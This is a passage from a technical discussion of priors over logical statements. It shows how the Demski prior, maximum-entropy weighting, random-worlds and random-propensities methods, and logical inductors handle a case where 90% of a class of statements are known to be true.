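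Manfred denied that the probabilities ought to be equal. In his view, a reasoner should take a prior that favours simple patterns and condition it on the 90% claim. The resulting probabilities would be around 0.9 but would differ between numbers, because some numbers fit more of the simple patterns than others. For example, if a property holds only of primes, then "the trillionth prime number" is a short description of a number that has it. Or if exactly one number is an exception, and the reasoner knows that it has a description shorter than 100 bits, the reasoner should suspect numbers with short descriptions. Manfred blamed the note's result on a poor method of updating, not on the preference for simplicity.

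He also said that information about how complex the property is justifies this preference. The participants were worried about cases where the reasoner has no such information. If it has checked a very large number of statements and found 90% of them true, with no pattern in which ones, it should expect about 90% of the next 10^100 to be true as well. Demski and Manfred were asked whether the reasoner would give 90% to each of these, or would put those with short descriptions closer to 50%.

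One reply was that the Demski prior can represent a source of random-looking truth values. A theory might state that φ(n) is true exactly when n has at least one of two unspecified properties, A and B. If A and B behave like independent fair coins, φ(n) is true 75% of the time. With five properties, the rule "A, B, C, or both D and E" gives 29/32, or 90.6%, and longer rules can get arbitrarily close to 90%. After enough observations, such theories should become probable.

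The same reply conceded that the simpler statements might still get probabilities closer to 50%. The two-property rule shows why: even when the reasoner has found the right theory about the source, the order of drawing can make its predictions wrong. If the sampler draws φ(n) before A(n) and B(n), the rule doesn't yet constrain φ(n), so a fair coin decides it. If all three are equally likely to be drawn first, the probability of φ(n) is 2/3 instead of 3/4, and if φ(n) is much shorter than the others, the probability is close to 1/2.

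Manfred's argument therefore supports unequal probabilities when there is reason to expect a pattern, but it doesn't justify the Demski prior in Christiano's case. In that case, the prior gives a short statement a probability of 50% because the sampler reached it early, even if every simple pattern has already failed.

### The proposed repairs

Hahn lists three ideas from the workshop and stresses that none is a finished proposal. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximise an entropy-like sum,

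−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where μ(φ) is 2^−ℓ for a sentence of length ℓ. (The note omits the minus sign.) The weights μ bring the bias back. Suppose the sum covers only the ten statements and their negations, and the reasoner knows that nine statements are true. At the maximum, the logarithm of each statement's odds is inversely proportional to its weight, so a statement one bit longer than another has the square of its odds. If each of the ten is one bit longer than the one before, they get about 59%, 67%, 80%, 94% and then more than 99%.

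With equal weights, every statement gets a probability of 90%. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* explains how this relates to counting. Most of the worlds that fit the evidence closely resemble one another, so a reasoner can work out their shared statistics and apply them to individuals. But this is the same as restart sampling from fair coins, and it depends on S in the same way.

Hahn finds it most promising to replace the claim "90% of the φ(n) are true" with "a φ(n) chosen at random according to μ is true with probability 90%". Short statements then count for more towards the 90%. The language has no symbol for μ, so this change would require new symbols and new coherence rules.

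Changing the quota is not enough by itself. With Demski's drawing chances, the numbers of one or two digits have about 17% of the total weight. Fair coins would use up a 10% quota after settling about 20% of the weight. These numbers would therefore still get about 50%, and nearly all the longer ones would get close to 100%. The new claim is also different information, because a reasoner who knows that one statement in ten is false doesn't know how much of the weight the false ones have. Any success would have to come from the new coherence rules, which have not been worked out yet.

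The third idea uses compression. If 90% of a long list of statements are true, a shorter list of sentences can encode their truth values, at about 0.47 bits per statement. The sampler could flip a fair coin for each sentence in the shorter list and derive the truth values of the φ statements from the results. For example, if exactly seven of eight statements are true, three sentences can encode the position of the false one in binary. Three fair coins then make every position equally likely, so each statement gets probability 7/8.

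Ten statements need four binary digits, which leaves six of the sixteen combinations unused. If the sampler settles the digits in order and excludes the unused combinations, it gives two of the statements a probability of 75% and the other eight about 94%. The expected squared error falls from 0.113 to 0.096, close to the 0.090 from restarting. The difficulty is making the sampler draw the encoding before the φ statements themselves. Hahn suggests drawing groups of sentences together, or favouring sentences that express more mathematics as well as short ones, but he considers this approach less promising than restating the claim.

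A commenter proposed the simpler change of drawing sentences from S uniformly instead of favouring short ones. If the frequency claim is given and all the φ statements are in S, each gets exactly 0.9, because they are all equally likely to come early. The commenter acknowledged that some bias would remain if S contained only part of the list. This method needs a finite S, because an infinite language has no uniform distribution.

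Uniform drawing also gives up the preference for simple theories, which, as another participant replied, to some extent defeats the purpose of the prior. Suppose S contains a general law, n of its instances and all their negations. The law can come out true only if the sampler draws it before making any instance false, so its probability is about 1/(n + 1). This is much higher than when restarting from fair coins, but it still goes to zero as S grows. The commenter thought this was acceptable, because he or she saw the preference for short sentences as a trick for making infinite sums finite and would rather have the reasoner learn that simple theories tend to be true. But as S grows and the probability of every law goes to zero, the reasoner would need more and more evidence to learn this.

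### Applying a frequency and learning one

The discussion separated two easily confused tasks. One is to learn from observed cases that about 90% of the statements in a class are true, and the other is to work out what this frequency implies for a particular statement in the class. A workshop participant called these generalization and specialization, and said that most proposals, including Demski's, could already generalize. Christiano's example is about specialization.

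Philosophers call the second task direct inference. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, study it with the random-worlds method. They treat all possible worlds of a given size as equally likely, condition on everything the reasoner knows, and take the limit as the worlds grow. For worlds of a fixed size, restart sampling draws from the same distribution if it decides every basic claim by a fair coin flip. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and all the reasoner knows about Eric is that he has jaundice, the method gives a probability of 0.8 that he has hepatitis.

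A statement can belong to several classes with different known frequencies. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are suitable statistics, and Bacchus and colleagues show that random worlds does this in the straightforward cases without a separate rule. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help if two classes overlap without one containing the other. Suppose φ is the only statement that two groups of ten have in common, and that exactly nine statements are true in one group and exactly two in the other. There are 81 possible combinations with φ true and 36 with φ false, so restart sampling gives φ a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds from the two groups, 9 to 1 and 1 to 4. That result is less obviously right than the 0.9 in Christiano's case, and Hahn describes his fourth requirement as subtle and difficult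 to formalise.

The same method does not learn from samples. If 90% of a sample of birds can fly, random worlds still gives a probability of 1/2 that a bird outside the sample can fly. Bacchus and colleagues report that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap apparently lost his enthusiasm for his own version of random worlds because of a similar problem. They discuss a variant, random propensities, that does learn from samples. For each property, it draws a propensity between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and uses it as the chance that any given individual has the property.

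Restart sampling can also do both tasks if it uses random propensities. If the reasoner knows that exactly nine of ten statements are true, each still gets 0.9, because the ten are interchangeable. The sampler keeps one draw in 11 on average, compared with about one in 102 with fair coins. If the reasoner has instead seen that 90 of 100 statements were true, the next statement gets a probability of 91/102, or about 89%.

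But Bacchus and colleagues find that the random-propensities variant learns "too often", even from unrepresentative samples. From the fact that all giraffes are tall, and nothing else, it infers that almost everything is tall. Samples in mathematics are often unrepresentative, because the cases a reasoner can settle are usually the easy ones. For example, 25 of the first 100 numbers are prime, so random propensities would give a number near 10^100 about a 25% chance of being prime, although only about 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime.

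| Method | Exactly 9 of 10 statements are true | 90 of 100 earlier statements were true |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting, fair coins | 0.9 for each | 0.5 for the next |
| Restarting, random propensities | 0.9 for each | 0.89 for the next |
| Sentence by sentence, in order of length | From 0.5 for the shortest to 0.998 | Can learn, but may stay nearer 0.5 for short statements |
| Logical inductor | Prices eventually add up to 9 | No guarantee after 100 cases |

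Logical inductors do learn frequencies, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for infinite sequences of statements that the axioms settle. In Christiano's case, the list is finite and the axioms never settle any individual φ(n). If someone adds the 90% claim as an axiom, the prices must eventually average 90 cents, but a market could also meet this condition by pricing the short statements at 50 cents and the others slightly above 90.

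The guarantees do apply to an endless series of groups of ten statements, each with exactly one false statement that the axioms eventually identify. If the false statement appears equally often in each position, and no quick program can guess which one it is better than chance, the probabilities assigned to all ten statements in a group approach 90% as the series continues.
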